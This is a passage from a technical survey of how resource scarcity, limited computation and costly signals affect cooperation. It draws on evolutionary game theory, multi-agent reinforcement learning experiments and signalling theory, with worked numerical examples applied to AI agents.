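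Tilman and colleagues' framework also includes cases where an agent never gains by being the first to switch, either from exploitation to restraint or the reverse. Starting conditions then determine whether the population ends up with only restrained agents in a rich environment or only exploiters in a poor one.

Their most surprising result concerns the standard model of harvesting from a shared stock. An agent that harvests with effort e earns

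e (pqη − w),

where η is the stock, p the price of the catch, q the efficiency of harvesting and w the cost of a unit of effort. One might expect boom and bust as harvesters exhaust the stock, cut back and return. Tilman and colleagues prove that this simple version never cycles. Profit depends on the stock and not directly on what other harvesters are doing, so following pays exactly as much as leading. If restrained harvesting alone would leave a profitable stock and intense harvesting alone an unprofitable one, the population settles at a stable mixture. They did find cycles when harvesters became more efficient as their strategy became more common, which adds to the gain from following.

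A stable mix of the two kinds of harvester can still be a poor outcome. Both kinds can persist only if they earn the same, which happens only where pqη = w. At that stock, every agent's profit is zero. The population has avoided collapse and kept some restrained members, but it has lost all the profit the resource could have provided.

### When a shrinking population makes contributing pay

Shortage can also change a game by changing how many agents play it. *Evolutionary games and population dynamics* (Hauert, Holmes and Doebeli, 2006) showed this for the public goods game, in which each cooperator contributes 1 to a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by r and divides it equally among all group members, including defectors, who contribute nothing. A cooperator in a group of S agents gets back r/S from its own contribution. With r = 4, it gets back 0.5 in a group of eight, a net loss,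 but 1.33 in a group of three, a net gain.

Each group has room for up to N agents, but some places stay empty when the population is sparse. Payoffs from the game add to birth rates. If defectors spread, contributions fall, births decline and the population thins out. Groups then become smaller, and contributing again yields more than defecting. With N = 8 and r = 4, cooperators have the advantage in the model when population density is below about 48 percent of its maximum. As cooperators spread, births rise, groups fill up and defectors regain the advantage.

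Hauert, Wakano and Doebeli (2008), in *Ecological public goods games*, worked out the possible results for groups of up to eight. If population density were constant and every group had eight members, cooperation would need r above 8. The table gives their thresholds for a baseline birth rate of 1 and two death rates.

| Long-run result | Death rate 1.2 | Death rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | r below 2.37 | Never |
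| Defectors only | Never | r below 2.55 |
| Both strategies persist | r from 2.37 to 6.53 | r from 2.55 to 7.10 |
| Cooperators only | r above 6.53 | r above 7.10 |

At the higher death rate, agents cannot sustain themselves without the public good. Even when r is high, the population dies out if it starts too sparse or with too many defectors, because cooperators then have too few partners to benefit from. A correction to the 2006 paper, published the same year, added that the two strategies can also persist in stable cycles, but only in a very small range of r.

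Unlike cooperators in the theft models, these cooperators actively help others. They still earn less than any defector in the same group, but they spread because contributing leaves them better off than defecting would, and because defectors more often end up in groups with fewer contributors.

The mechanism works only if groups shrink with the population. If a platform always assembled teams of eight AI agents, a fall in the total number of agents would leave the return on contributing unchanged. The mechanism also fails in the two-player prisoner's dilemma, because that game always needs two players. Zhang and Hui (2011), in *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback and the Invasion of Cooperation in Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, found that high mortality can help cooperators invade in that game too, but only if cooperators meet each other more often than they would by chance.

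### Learning agents in scarce environments

*Adaptive dynamics of eco-evolutionary repeated games* (2026) points out that most feedback models give each agent a fixed move rather than a way of responding to past interactions. Experiments with learning agents relax that assumption. In the best-known early experiments, described in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained small neural networks by trial and error. These agents had no language and no knowledge beyond the games they played.

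In Gathering, two agents collect apples that reappear after a delay. Each can fire a beam, and two hits tag the other agent, which removes it from the game for a set time. Tagging earns no reward, so an agent's only reason to do it is to have the apples to itself. After 40 million training steps, agents fired more often in environments where apples reappeared slowly or tagged agents stayed out longer. When apples were very plentiful, an agent could not collect them all even without a rival, and it did not learn to attack.

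Requejo and Camacho's 2013 model has the same kind of scarcity but gives the opposite result, probably because of what attackers lose by attacking. Its thieves use up resources on an attack even when the victim has nothing. An attacker in Gathering loses only time it could have spent collecting apples, which is worth little when apples are scarce. In return, it has all the new apples to itself for a while.

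Leibo and colleagues also varied the agents. Those with larger networks attacked more in Gathering but cooperated more in Wolfpack, a game in which two wolves earn more by catching prey together. Leibo and colleagues attribute both results to the harder strategy in each game, since aiming at a moving rival takes more capacity to learn than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more than hunting alone. The results are therefore poor evidence that capability in general makes agents either aggressive or cooperative. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, in Gathering probably because the benefit of removing a rival comes later. In standard repeated games, by contrast, a longer future helps to sustain cooperation.

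Agents could not destroy the resource in either game, but they could in the one studied in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017). Twelve agents harvested apples that grew back faster when more apples remained nearby and not at all once an area was bare. Agents could also use a beam to remove one another from play for 25 steps.

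Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes the agents harvested clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. They then became so efficient that they stripped the map, and at the worst point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random. From about episode 1,500 the harvest recovered and eventually slightly exceeded its original level. The agents had learned to tag each other, first when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. Tagging kept some agents out of play at any given time, so fewer harvested at once and the apples could grow back. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the tagging beam, agents learned much less sustainable behaviour.

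The commons recovered through conflict, and whether that counts as cooperation depends on how cooperation is measured. In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could use the beam. It took over a territory, harvested it sustainably and collected more than the others. Inequality was higher on maps where agents could shut one another out.

Later papers mostly describe learning agents the same way. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (2026) describes the same three phases as typical of the commons game. *SocialJax* (2025), a suite of such games for testing learning agents, includes an open harvesting game in which one defector is enough to severely reduce the other players' returns. *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* (2026) treats scarcity as one of several disruptions that make cooperation harder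 to maintain among agents trained on their own rewards.

*An Evolutionary Computation Framework for Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Mean-Field Environmental Feedback* (Wang, Hua and Liu, 2026) adds learning agents to Weitz and colleagues' environment. The agents keep a running estimate of what each action earns and usually choose the action with the higher estimate. A fast-changing environment could reach one of its extremes before the agents had adapted. If the resource level n reaches zero, it stays there, because its rate of change is proportional to n(1 − n). A slower environment gave agents time to learn while recovery was still possible. When the feedback was self-reinforcing, the result also depended heavily on the initial resource level and on which action the agents favoured at the start. A fast environmental response can therefore lead to permanent depletion in this model, whereas it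 prevents cycles in Tilman and colleagues' model, partly because the resources there recover by themselves once the pressure on them falls.

### What exploitation costs when little is left

This view differs from the preceding one on whether shortage lowers the return on exploitation faster than the return on restraint. Requejo and Camacho conclude that it does for theft. The feedback models leave the question open, and the harvesting formula shows that the answer can depend on the cost of effort. Suppose one agent harvests with effort 1 and another with effort 3, pq is 1 and each unit of effort costs 0.3. At a stock of 0.5 they earn 0.2 and 0.6. At a stock of 0.2 they lose 0.1 and 0.3, so the restrained agent does better. If effort cost nothing, the heavy harvester would earn three times as much as the other at every stock, and shortage would never favour restraint.

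How depletion changes the payoffs also matters for AI agents that share an overloaded service. If they pay for every request, including failed ones, sending many requests stops being worthwhile as capacity runs out. If failed requests are free, the agent that sends the most will usually get the largest share of the remaining capacity.

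## The case that limited computation makes cooperation rational

Computing power can be the scarce resource too. Since the 1980s, game theorists have studied players who reason perfectly but must carry out their strategies with limited memory, or lose points for using more of it. In some of these models, cheating takes more memory than it is worth, so cooperation becomes each player's best choice. In others, players save memory by giving up the ability to punish, and cooperation collapses.

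### Why a known ending undoes cooperation

Suppose two players play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and both know the number of rounds in advance. Neither can punish the other for defecting in round ten, because no round follows it, so both defect. Since they will defect in round ten whatever happens earlier, cooperating in round nine brings no later benefit, and they defect then too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Each player ends with 10 points, when steady cooperation would have given each of them 30.

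Game theorists call this argument backward induction. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing its own strategy while the other's stays the same. The mathematician Abraham Neyman notes in his survey *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* that every equilibrium of this game leads to defection in every round, although people in experiments often cooperate. Backward induction works only if the players know which round is last, so it doesn't apply to Nowak's condition for repetition, which assumes that another round is always possible.

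### Too few states to count the rounds

In *Bounded complexity justifies cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma*, Neyman (1985) kept the assumption that players maximise their payoffs but limited the complexity of their strategies. Each player must use a finite automaton with a limited number of states. In each state the automaton makes a fixed move, and the other player's move determines the next state. A complete plan for ten rounds must specify a move for each of the 1,023 possible sequences of the other player's earlier moves. An automaton with 1,023 states can carry out any such plan, but a small one can carry out very few.

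The grim trigger strategy has two states: it cooperates until the other player defects, then defects for the rest of the game. Two players who use it get 30 points each over ten rounds. A player who instead defects for the first time in round k gets 3 points in each earlier round, 5 in round k and 1 in each later round, which adds up to 2k + 12. The total is 28 for round eight, 30 for round nine and 32 for round ten, so the only profitable change is to defect in round ten alone, which gains 2 points.

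An automaton needs ten states to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth. Its partner cooperates throughout the first nine rounds, so it receives the same input each time. If it returned to an earlier state during those rounds, it would keep repeating the same cooperative states and never defect. Players with two to nine states therefore cannot gain by abandoning grim trigger, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium even though both players know when the game ends.

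Tit-for-tat is easier to exploit because it forgives. A player with five states can repeat a cycle of four cooperations and one defection, which earns 31 points against tit-for-tat in ten rounds, compared with 30 for constant cooperation. The defection in round five loses 1 point, since it earns 5 and then 0 instead of 3 and 3, but the defection in round ten gains 2 because tit-for-tat has no chance to retaliate. *Rationality and Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides, describes tit-for-tat as an equilibrium whenever players have at least two states and fewer states than rounds. In the ten-round game, this is correct if exploiting a cooperator earns 4 points, but if it earns 5, the equilibrium holds only if players have at most four states.

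Deducting points for each state of memory can remove the same temptation. A grim-trigger player needs eight more states to defect in round ten and gains only 2 points, so any deduction above 0.25 points per state makes the change unprofitable. Against tit-for-tat, the deduction must exceed one third of a point per state, because the five-state pattern gains 1 point with three extra states. Longer games need smaller deductions, since the final defection still gains only 2 points but takes more states to time. With grim trigger and a hundred rounds, about 0.02 points per state is enough. However, any deduction also gives players a reason to shrink their automata, which is a serious problem.

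### Filling up a larger memory

A player can have enough states to count the rounds and still be unable to use them for counting. Neyman's 1985 theorem covers games of T rounds in which both players have between T^(1/k) and T^k states, where k is any positive whole number. If the game is long enough, it has an equilibrium in which average payoffs are within 1/k of the payoff from full cooperation. For k = 2 and 10,000 rounds, the range is 100 to 100 million states, so many players within it could count to 10,000.

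The equilibrium works by giving memory something else to do. Players begin with a string of moves that Rubinstein (2021), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, calls "a password to heaven". The computer scientists Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis published a version of the idea in 1994, and the University of Illinois slides outline it in four steps:

1. Each player chooses a random string of moves, its "business card", and plays it in the opening rounds.
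2. For the same number of rounds, the players even out any difference in their scores that the exchange has caused.
3. They cooperate for a long stretch.
4. Both play back a combination of the two cards, defecting where the cards differ and cooperating where they match. Then they return to step 3.

If either player breaks this pattern, the other defects for the rest of the game. Each player needs the other's card to work out the combination, so it has to remember that card through every stretch of cooperation. The two make the same moves during the playback, so neither exploits the other.

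A rough example shows why this leaves players little spare memory for cheating. Suppose the cards have ten moves, each loop of steps 3 and 4 takes 100 rounds, and the game lasts 10,000 rounds. There are 1,024 possible cards, and an automaton needs a separate set of about 100 states for each, or roughly 102,400 in all. Suppose it can have no more than that. To defect in the last round against a partner with one particular card, a player would need about 10,000 states for that card, because it would have to track its position in the whole game. It could free the extra 9,900 states only by giving up its ability to remember about 99 other cards.

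On average, the player would lose far more than it gained from that trade. It has a 1 in 1,024 chance of meeting the chosen card and gaining 2 points. It has nearly a 1 in 10 chance of meeting a card it can no longer play back, and it would then face defection for almost the entire game. The expected gain is about 0.002 points and the expected loss about 1,800. Even when everyone follows the scheme, it lowers the average payoff in this example from 3 to about 2.9, because on average half the playback rounds are mutual defections. Longer stretches of cooperation would bring the average closer to 3.

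Players with more memory need longer cards. Each extra move doubles the number of possibilities, so there are about a million possible cards with twenty moves. But the cards must stay short compared with the game. If the number of states grows exponentially with the number of rounds, a card long enough to fill the memory would be about as long as the game.

The later theorems put the limit in the same place. In Neyman's survey, the players have m₁ and m₂ states, with m₁ the smaller number. As the game gets longer, m₁ must increase without limit, but slowly enough that

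(log m₁)/T → 0.

The equilibria then include, in the limit, every achievable pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least what it can guarantee itself, which is 1 in this game. Full cooperation is among them. Only the player with less memory has to be below the exponential bound, as Neyman's *Finitely Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1998) also notes. Papadimitriou and Yannakakis had proved the result for a narrower set of payoffs, under the same condition on the smaller automaton. They had also proved a further result for the case where both players are below the bound. If every player instead has at least e^(cT) states, for a constant c that depends on the game, the only equilibria are those of unlimited players, which in the prisoner's dilemma means defection in every round.

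These theorems show that cooperation is possible, not that it will happen. Permanent defection is also always an equilibrium, and it takes only one state. The card exchange also requires both players to know an elaborate procedure before they meet. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) doubt that strategies this complex can explain why people cooperate.

### When saving memory removes the threat

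The economist Ariel Rubinstein reached nearly the opposite conclusion by leaving memory unlimited but assuming that players prefer to have less of it. In *Finite Automata Play the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Rubinstein, 1986), the game never ends, so backward induction has no last round to start from. Players care first about their average payoff. Between automata that give the same average, they prefer the one with fewer states, counting all states whether or not they are used.

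If both players use grim trigger, neither ever defects, so neither enters the punishment state. A player can delete that state, keep its average of 3 and save the fee. This leaves a one-state automaton that always cooperates, which the other player can exploit in every round. Tit-for-tat fails for the same reason. Rubinstein compares this with institutions and human abilities that decay without regular use.

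The same problem arises in the ten-round game when each state reduces a player's payoff by 0.25. A grim-trigger player then can't gain by adding eight states, but can gain by deleting one. Two grim-trigger players are therefore not in equilibrium for any positive deduction per state.

A threat can survive if it uses states that the player needs anyway. In one of Rubinstein's examples, each automaton has a "Take" state, in which it defects, and a "Give" state, in which it cooperates. One player starts in Take and the other in Give, and they swap roles every round. A player in Take stays there until the other cooperates, so it punishes a refusal to give by continuing to take. With payoffs of 5 and 0, each player averages 2.5 per round, which is better than mutual defection but worse than mutual cooperation.

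Rubinstein proved in 1986 that players cannot sustain mutual cooperation if they can discard states from their automata at any point in the game. In the long run they either always defect or take turns exploiting each other, in proportions that leave both better off than mutual defection would. An automaton without spare states has no separate punishment to impose, so a defection can only move it to another point in its normal cycle. If that cycle included mutual cooperation, some player could always find a profitable moment to defect.

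The result depends heavily on when players can discard states. Dilip Abreu and Rubinstein changed this assumption in 1988 by having each player choose an automaton once, before the game. Full cooperation then becomes possible if the players start by showing that they can punish. In Rubinstein's two-state example, both players defect in the first round and cooperate from then on. Each player needs its punishment state for the first round, so deleting it would lower its average payoff. In the 1986 model, a player would delete the state as soon as that round was over. An AI agent that rented memory by the hour would be closer to the 1986 case.

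Rubinstein's example uses a payoff of 4 for exploiting a cooperator. If the payoff were 5, one round of punishment would be too short. A player who always defected would alternate between payoffs of 5 and 1, averaging 3 while using only one state. The automata would therefore have to open with two rounds of mutual defection and also punish for two rounds.

Abreu and Rubinstein's equilibria still exclude many unequal outcomes. Hernández and Solan (2014), in *Bounded Computational Capacity Equilibrium*, made these possible again by subtracting an amount c from a player's payoff for each state in its automaton and letting players choose among automata at random. Any achievable pair of average payoffs is then possible, as long as each player gets more than it would from mutual defection. In their main example, one player averages 19/6 and the other 7/6. The players repeat a cycle of six rounds: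 one of mutual defection, two of mutual cooperation and three in which the same player exploits the other.

As in Abreu and Rubinstein's model, the players open with a long run of mutual defection. They then play a long, fixed sequence of cooperation and defection, which Hernández and Solan call babbling. To save states, each automaton reuses a few of its babbling states to play the six-round pattern. The reused states accept either move without starting a punishment, so a partner who knew which they were could exploit them. Each player therefore chooses them at random, and a partner who guesses wrong usually has to go through the whole opening run of defection again as punishment. Searching for the reused states would take many more states than the equilibrium automaton has.

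The penalty per state, c, must therefore be high enough to discourage a search but low enough that players keep their large automata. In the proof, the automata have about k³ states, where k is a parameter, and c must lie between 12/k⁴ and η/(4k³), where η is slightly less than the smaller player's gain over mutual defection. With k = 1,000, the automata have about a billion states, so c must be between 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ and about 4.2 × 10⁻¹¹ points per round, or 0.012 to 0.042 for the whole automaton. This delicate arrangement isn't needed for mutual cooperation, which Abreu and Rubinstein had already shown how to sustain.

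### Charging for computation directly

Counting states is only one way to measure the complexity of a strategy. Halpern and Pass let players choose any computer program, then reduce each player's payoff according to the program's running time, memory use or length. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known number of rounds, this gives a much simpler cooperative equilibrium, in which both players use tit-for-tat.

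In this version, two cooperators gain 3 each and two defectors lose 3 each. If only one player defects, the defector gains 5 and the cooperator loses 5. There are N rounds, and payoffs in round m are multiplied by δ^m, where δ is between 0.5 and 1. At the start of each round, each player receives the other's last move as an input. Storing information between rounds reduces a program's payoff by at least α. Tit-for-tat only copies its input, so it avoids this penalty.

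The best reply to tit-for-tat would be to cooperate until the last round and then defect. This gains 2 points in round N, worth 2δ^N, but the player must keep track of the round number and pay for memory. Tit-for-tat is therefore an equilibrium if N is greater than 2 and

α ≥ 2δ^N.

With δ = 0.9, the memory charge needed to deter a last-round defection is at least 0.70 in a ten-round game but only 0.01 in a fifty-round game. Programs without memory do no better, because they can defect at random but cannot restrict defection to the last round. Defecting earlier gains 2 points but loses at least 6 in the following round.

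This avoids Rubinstein's problem because keeping the ability to punish defection carries no penalty. In Rubinstein's model, tit-for-tat has two states, and a player can drop one of them by always cooperating. In Halpern and Pass's model, neither strategy uses memory, so a player gains nothing by giving up the ability to punish. They note that other penalties can be added, provided that programs as simple as tit-for-tat incur none. A small penalty for reading the other player's move would bring the problem back, since a player who always cooperates doesn't need to read it. LLM agents usually do incur such a penalty, because they are charged for the tokens they read.

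Halpern and Pass also suggest testing whether people behave differently when a counter shows how many rounds remain. They should if their cooperation depends on the effort of remembering the round number. The same test would be easy to run on AI agents, which often receive the round number in their instructions.

In Yishay Mor and Jeffrey Rosenschein's *Time and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the game lasts for N ticks of a clock, and each comparison a player makes takes one tick. If either player isn't ready to move, both get nothing for that tick. Grim trigger can move on every tick because it needs only one comparison per round, to check the other player's last move. A player who wants to defect only at the end must also compare a counter with N, so it misses a tick, and a grim-trigger partner treats the delay as a defection. With ten ticks and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this player can earn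 at most 25, compared with 30 for cooperating throughout.

The result depends on players being unable to prepare a strategy for every possible N in advance. A player with an unlimited table of strategies could look up the right one as soon as it learned how long the game would last.

### What a single mistake does

Mor and Rosenschein object that cooperation based on exhausting an automaton's memory is "highly non-robust" and collapses when there is noise. Suppose each player in the card exchange accidentally makes a wrong move once in a thousand rounds. Between them they make a mistake about every 500 rounds, and the first one sets off permanent defection. In a game of 10,000 rounds, they would typically defect in about 95 percent of the rounds. The players could agree to overlook a few errors in the playback, but a player could then remember only part of the card and use the saved states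 to count rounds.

Their own equilibrium has the same weakness, since players using grim trigger never forgive a defection either. They suggest letting players leave a partner and wait for a new one, which a player can do whenever its partner fails to cooperate. If each new partner is cooperative with probability at least q, a player will leave about 1/q times on average before finding a cooperative one, or four times if q is a quarter. The total payoff it loses compared with full cooperation does not grow with the length of the game. In Smirnov's survival-cost model, by contrast, the freedom to change partners would help defectors find new victims. Which effect is larger presumably depends on how quickly players can find new partners and whether defectors can find them just as easily.

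### Buying memory, and players of very unequal size

Neyman's theorems assume that players cannot exceed their memory limits. If players can buy more memory, defecting at the end is worthwhile only if it gains them more than the extra states cost. In the 10,000-round card exchange, a player would need about 10 million extra states to defect in the last round against every possible card, and would gain only 2 points. A price above 0.0000002 points per state would deter this. But any positive price also makes it worthwhile to delete the state for permanent defection, which the players never enter as long as both follow the procedure. Steve Omohundro has drawn on the memory argument in discussing self-improving AI systems, which might be able to expand their own memory.

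Counting states also makes memory requirements look larger than they are for a computer. Each extra bit of memory doubles the number of possible states, so 4 bits are enough to count ten rounds and 20 bits to count a million. Under Neyman's condition on log m₁, the smaller player's memory, measured in bits, must become negligible compared with the number of rounds. A player that records every move the other makes uses one bit per round, which is too much to meet this condition.

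The theorems therefore do not cover most LLM agents. An agent that keeps the transcript of a ten-round game in its context has enough memory for any strategy in that game. If both agents do so, backward induction applies again and only defection is an equilibrium. Such agents might still cooperate because they fail to reason backwards or because their training makes them cooperative, but not because they lack memory. The theorems are more relevant to small, fixed programs that interact with each other many thousands of times.

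Cooperation can survive almost intact if only one player is short of memory. Suppose one player in the ten-round game has between two and seven states and the other has at least ten. The larger player cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the last, or earlier if the smaller one defects first. The smaller player uses grim trigger. The larger player earns 32 and the smaller earns 27. The smaller player would gain by defecting shortly before its partner, but even with seven states it can delay its first defection only until round seven, which would earn it 26. This limit stops the unravelling. With eight states, the smaller player could defect in round eight and earn 28, so the equilibrium would fail. Halpern and Pass find a similar equilibrium when using memory lowers only one player's payoff.

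A larger memory gives a much greater advantage in games of pure conflict. In matching pennies, one player wins by matching the other's choice and the other wins by choosing differently, so each tries to be unpredictable. Neyman's survey gives a theorem by Elchanan Ben-Porath showing that an automaton needs exponentially more states than its opponent to gain a decisive advantage. The smaller player can choose a long cycle of moves at random, and there are too many possible cycles for a moderately larger automaton to recognise. With two possible moves, each state the smaller player adds roughly doubles the number the larger one needs. If the smaller player has ten bits of memory, or 1,024 states, the larger one needs more than about 1,024 bits.

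A player cannot use prediction in this way to push an opponent below the mutual-defection payoff of 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. The opponent can get at least 1 in every round by always defecting, a strategy that needs only one state, however large the other player's memory is.

### Equilibrium is not evolution

All of these results, from Neyman's theorems to Halpern and Pass's model, are about equilibrium, meaning whether a player who knew the other's strategy could gain by changing its own. None of them shows that selection would lead a population to cooperate or keep it cooperating. Hernández and Solan mention that a randomised automaton can represent a population of different types, but they don't model how the numbers of each type would change.

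Rubinstein's problem also arises under selection. Suppose a well-mixed population plays the ten-round game in pairs, and every agent uses grim trigger, always cooperates or always defects. Each state in an agent's strategy reduces its score by 0.25 points per game. Without defectors, grim-trigger players and unconditional cooperators both earn 30 points before this deduction. Unconditional cooperators need one state fewer, so they slowly replace the grim-trigger players. A defector earns 50 points against an unconditional cooperator but only 14 against grim trigger, so defectors can invade once grim-trigger players make up less than about 56 percent of the population.

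If defectors then eliminate the unconditional cooperators, the outcome depends on how many grim-trigger players are left. If they make up more than about 7 percent of the population, they meet one another often enough to outgrow the defectors, and cooperation returns. Below that share, defection takes over permanently unless something else brings cooperators together. Halpern and Pass make punishment free, which removes the steady advantage of unconditional cooperators, but in a small population unconditional cooperators could still become common enough by chance for defectors to invade.

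## The case that costly signals let cooperators find each other

Cooperators do best when they mostly meet one another. In a well-mixed population, this requires them to recognise each other. Saying that they cooperate is not enough, because a defector can say the same and exploit whoever believes it. Since the 1970s, economists and biologists have worked out when a costly signal solves this problem. A self-funding AI agent could signal by using computing time, spending money or working for others, but these signals differ greatly in what others can learn from them.

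### When a signal separates honest senders from cheats

The economist Michael Spence set out the basic argument in 1973 with a model of hiring. Employers cannot observe an applicant's ability, but they can see how much education the applicant has. Education in this model does not make people more productive, but it still reveals ability if less able people have to spend so much more money, time and effort to get it that only able people gain from it. Penn and Számadó's critical history of the subject, *The Handicap Principle* (2019), identifies this difference in cost as the essential assumption.

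With two types of sender, the condition for a signal to separate them is

cost to an honest sender < benefit of being believed < cost to a cheat.

Suppose being believed is worth 10, and the signal costs an honest sender 4 and a cheat 12. The honest sender gains 6 by sending it and the cheat would lose 2, so only honest senders use it and receivers can safely believe it. If the signal costs both types 4, both gain 6 and both send it. Receivers then learn nothing from the signal and stop responding, so nobody has a reason to send it. Raising the cost to 12 for everyone doesn't help, because honest senders would also stop.

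A difference in benefits can deter cheats just as a difference in costs can. If the signal costs everyone 4, but being believed is worth 10 to an honest sender and only 3 to a cheat, the cheat again stays silent. This version suits cooperation well, since a partner may soon discover a cheat and leave.

In 1975 the biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed a similar idea for animals, which he called the handicap principle. A peacock's tail makes survival harder, so a male that has survived with a large one must be strong, and a female can trust the tail as evidence. Early mathematical models did not support the principle, partly because a choosy female's offspring would inherit the handicap along with the quality. In 1977 Zahavi added that males might adjust their displays to their condition, with the same display harming a strong male less. In Alan Grafen's 1990 formal model of this second idea, each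 male chooses how much to display, each increase harms better males less, and better males display more at equilibrium. Many biologists took Grafen's result as proof of the handicap principle.

### Contributing to the group as a signal

A costly signal, such as a peacock's tail, need not benefit others. Gintis, Smith and Bowles (2001), in *Costly Signaling and Cooperation*, asked whether helping others could itself be such a signal. In their model, each member of a group of n can provide a benefit g to every other member at a cost to itself. Members don't meet repeatedly, and contributors are no more likely than others to meet contributors, so nobody would contribute without some further reward.

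The reward comes from alliances. Members differ in a hidden quality, such as strength or skill. Contributing costs a high-quality member c and a low-quality member c′. Each member then chooses one ally and gains h if the ally is of high quality and l if not. A member receives s from everyone who chooses it. If high-quality members make up a share p of the group, and only they contribute, everyone who looks for a contributor must choose among those pn members. Each contributor therefore attracts 1/p allies on average and earns s/p. Honest signalling is an equilibrium if

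c < s/p < c′ and h > l,

and if checking who contributed costs less than the expected gain from a better ally.

The earlier numbers fit this model. If 30 percent of members are of high quality and each alliance is worth 3, a contributor earns 3/0.3 = 10. Contributing costs high-quality members 4 and low-quality members 12, so only high-quality members contribute. The equilibrium holds only while the high-quality share is between 25 and 75 percent. Below 25 percent, each contributor attracts so many allies that low-quality members would gain by contributing too. Above 75 percent, each contributor attracts too few allies to cover even the high-quality members' cost.

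Gintis and colleagues also use the replicator equation to ask how signalling could start. A population in which nobody contributes is stable, because a lone contributor lowers its own payoff and nobody is looking for contributors. But only a few members need to look for them before contributing can spread. Suppose that ten members of a group of 100 follow the rule "contribute if you are of high quality", and that three of those ten are of high quality. Contributing lowers the three members' payoffs by 12 in total. Four members who choose only contributors as allies would provide 12 in return, so contributing spreads if there are more than four. Choosing contributors also spreads if checking lowers payoffs only slightly. Chance could bring a group to this point, and Gintis and colleagues argue that the reverse change is much less likely, since most members would have to stop signalling and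 checking at about the same time.

Signalling can begin in two other ways in this model. A high-quality member who benefits directly from contributing will do so even when nobody is watching, and others will then learn to look for contributions. Kinship can have the same effect, because the benefit to relatives helps offset the cost of contributing. In a group of 100 with c = 4 and g = 0.1, the offset exceeds the cost when relatedness is above about 0.4. Once signalling is established among relatives, it can continue after strangers join. Exact copies of an AI agent would easily pass this threshold, but they would have no differences in quality to signal until strangers arrived.

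Selection could also undermine the equilibrium. High-quality members earn more, so if offspring always inherit quality, the high-quality share rises. In the example it would reach 75 percent, where contributing no longer has an advantage. The equilibrium survives if inheritance is imperfect. If a tenth of each type's offspring are of the other type, Gintis and colleagues' equation puts the high-quality share at 71 percent, just below that limit. Software is copied much more faithfully than that, so a population of AI agents might lose the differences that make the signal informative.

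The equilibrium conditions do not contain g, the benefit to the group, so members could equally well show their strength by brawling or destroying property. Gintis and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes do, but suggest several reasons why helpful signals might prevail. Someone who provides more for the group may also provide more for an ally, and observers with nothing else to go on may prefer whoever has helped them most. Generosity also attracts observers. Among the Meriam people of the Torres Strait, hunters provide sea turtles for feasts attended by about 175 people on average, far more than a hunter would reach by feeding one household. Groups with helpful signals may also outlast others. These tendencies are plausible, but Gintis and colleagues do not claim that helpful signals always prevail.

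A larger limitation for explaining how cooperators find each other is that "quality" in this model means ability. Contributors show that they can help with little sacrifice, and allies want them for that reason. The contribution is real cooperation, but it doesn't show whether the contributor would cheat in a private deal where cheating is profitable, unless the same trait governs both behaviors.

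### Whether honesty requires waste

The separating condition sets an upper limit on the honest sender's cost but no lower limit. If that cost falls from 4 to 0, the signal works even better, because the cheat still faces a cost of 12 for a benefit of 10. Lachmann, Számadó and Bergstrom (2001) made this point against the handicap principle in *Cost and conflict in animal signals and human language*. In their simplest example, advertising any quality up to one's true level costs nothing and advertising more is fatal, so everyone signals honestly at no cost. They then proved that honest signals can also cost almost nothing under less drastic cost functions, as long as the cost rises steeply just above the sender's true quality.

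Their comparison of peacocks and sparrows shows why such signals might be costly. A male sparrow's black bib indicates his fighting ability and takes very little to produce. Other sparrows can test that ability by starting a fight, and they attack those that exaggerate it. A peahen cannot check a male's genes before choosing a mate, so his tail has to be costly to produce. Lachmann and colleagues predict that animals will use signals that take little to produce when their interests coincide or when receivers can verify the message, and costly signals otherwise.

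Penalties imposed by receivers also have the advantage that senders cannot reduce them. When the effort of producing a signal keeps it honest, selection favours senders who can produce it with less effort, which gradually removes that safeguard. However, receivers sometimes misread an honest signal and punish the sender, so penalties work best when signals are precise.

Penn and Számadó go further and want biologists to abandon the handicap principle. They object that Zahavi's argument is circular, since it explains costly signals by their reliability and reliable signals by their cost. They also argue that Grafen's model never supported the principle. In that model, males invest the amount that brings the greatest return, as in any other trade-off, and selection does not favour waste for its own sake. They think many field researchers made a related mistake by measuring what honest animals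 spend on signals instead of what a cheat would lose.

This dispute is partly about words. Zahavi later wrote that a reliable signal must cost a cheat more than the cheat gains from it, which is half of the separating condition. Lachmann and colleagues concede that honest signals will be costly where nature restricts the possible costs. A begging chick, for example, may attract predators whether or not it is hungry. The criticism therefore removes only the claim that honest senders must waste something, and Spence's argument still holds.

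Signals may also evolve to be only partly honest. Suppose a signal costs an honest sender 2 and a cheat 4, and a response is worth 10 to either. If receivers always responded, a cheat would gain 6 by signaling, so the signal would not separate honest senders from cheats. If receivers respond only 40 percent of the time, the expected benefit falls to 4. The cheat is then indifferent and signals only sometimes, while the honest sender still gains 2, so the signal is informative but unreliable. Kane and Zollman (2015), in *An Evolutionary Comparison of the Handicap Principle and Hybrid Equilibrium Theories*, simulated evolution in a game where one player decides whether to give a resource to another who may not need it. When both outcomes were possible, partial honesty was far more likely to evolve than full honesty maintained by high signal costs.

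### What burning compute shows

An AI agent could prove that it has spent computing power by solving a problem that takes many steps to solve but few to check. In 1992 Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring such a calculation for each email to deter junk mail, and engineers now call the method proof-of-work. If each calculation cost a tenth of a cent, sending a million messages would cost an extra $1,000, while an ordinary correspondent would pay almost nothing. The method works because junk mailers gain so little from each message.

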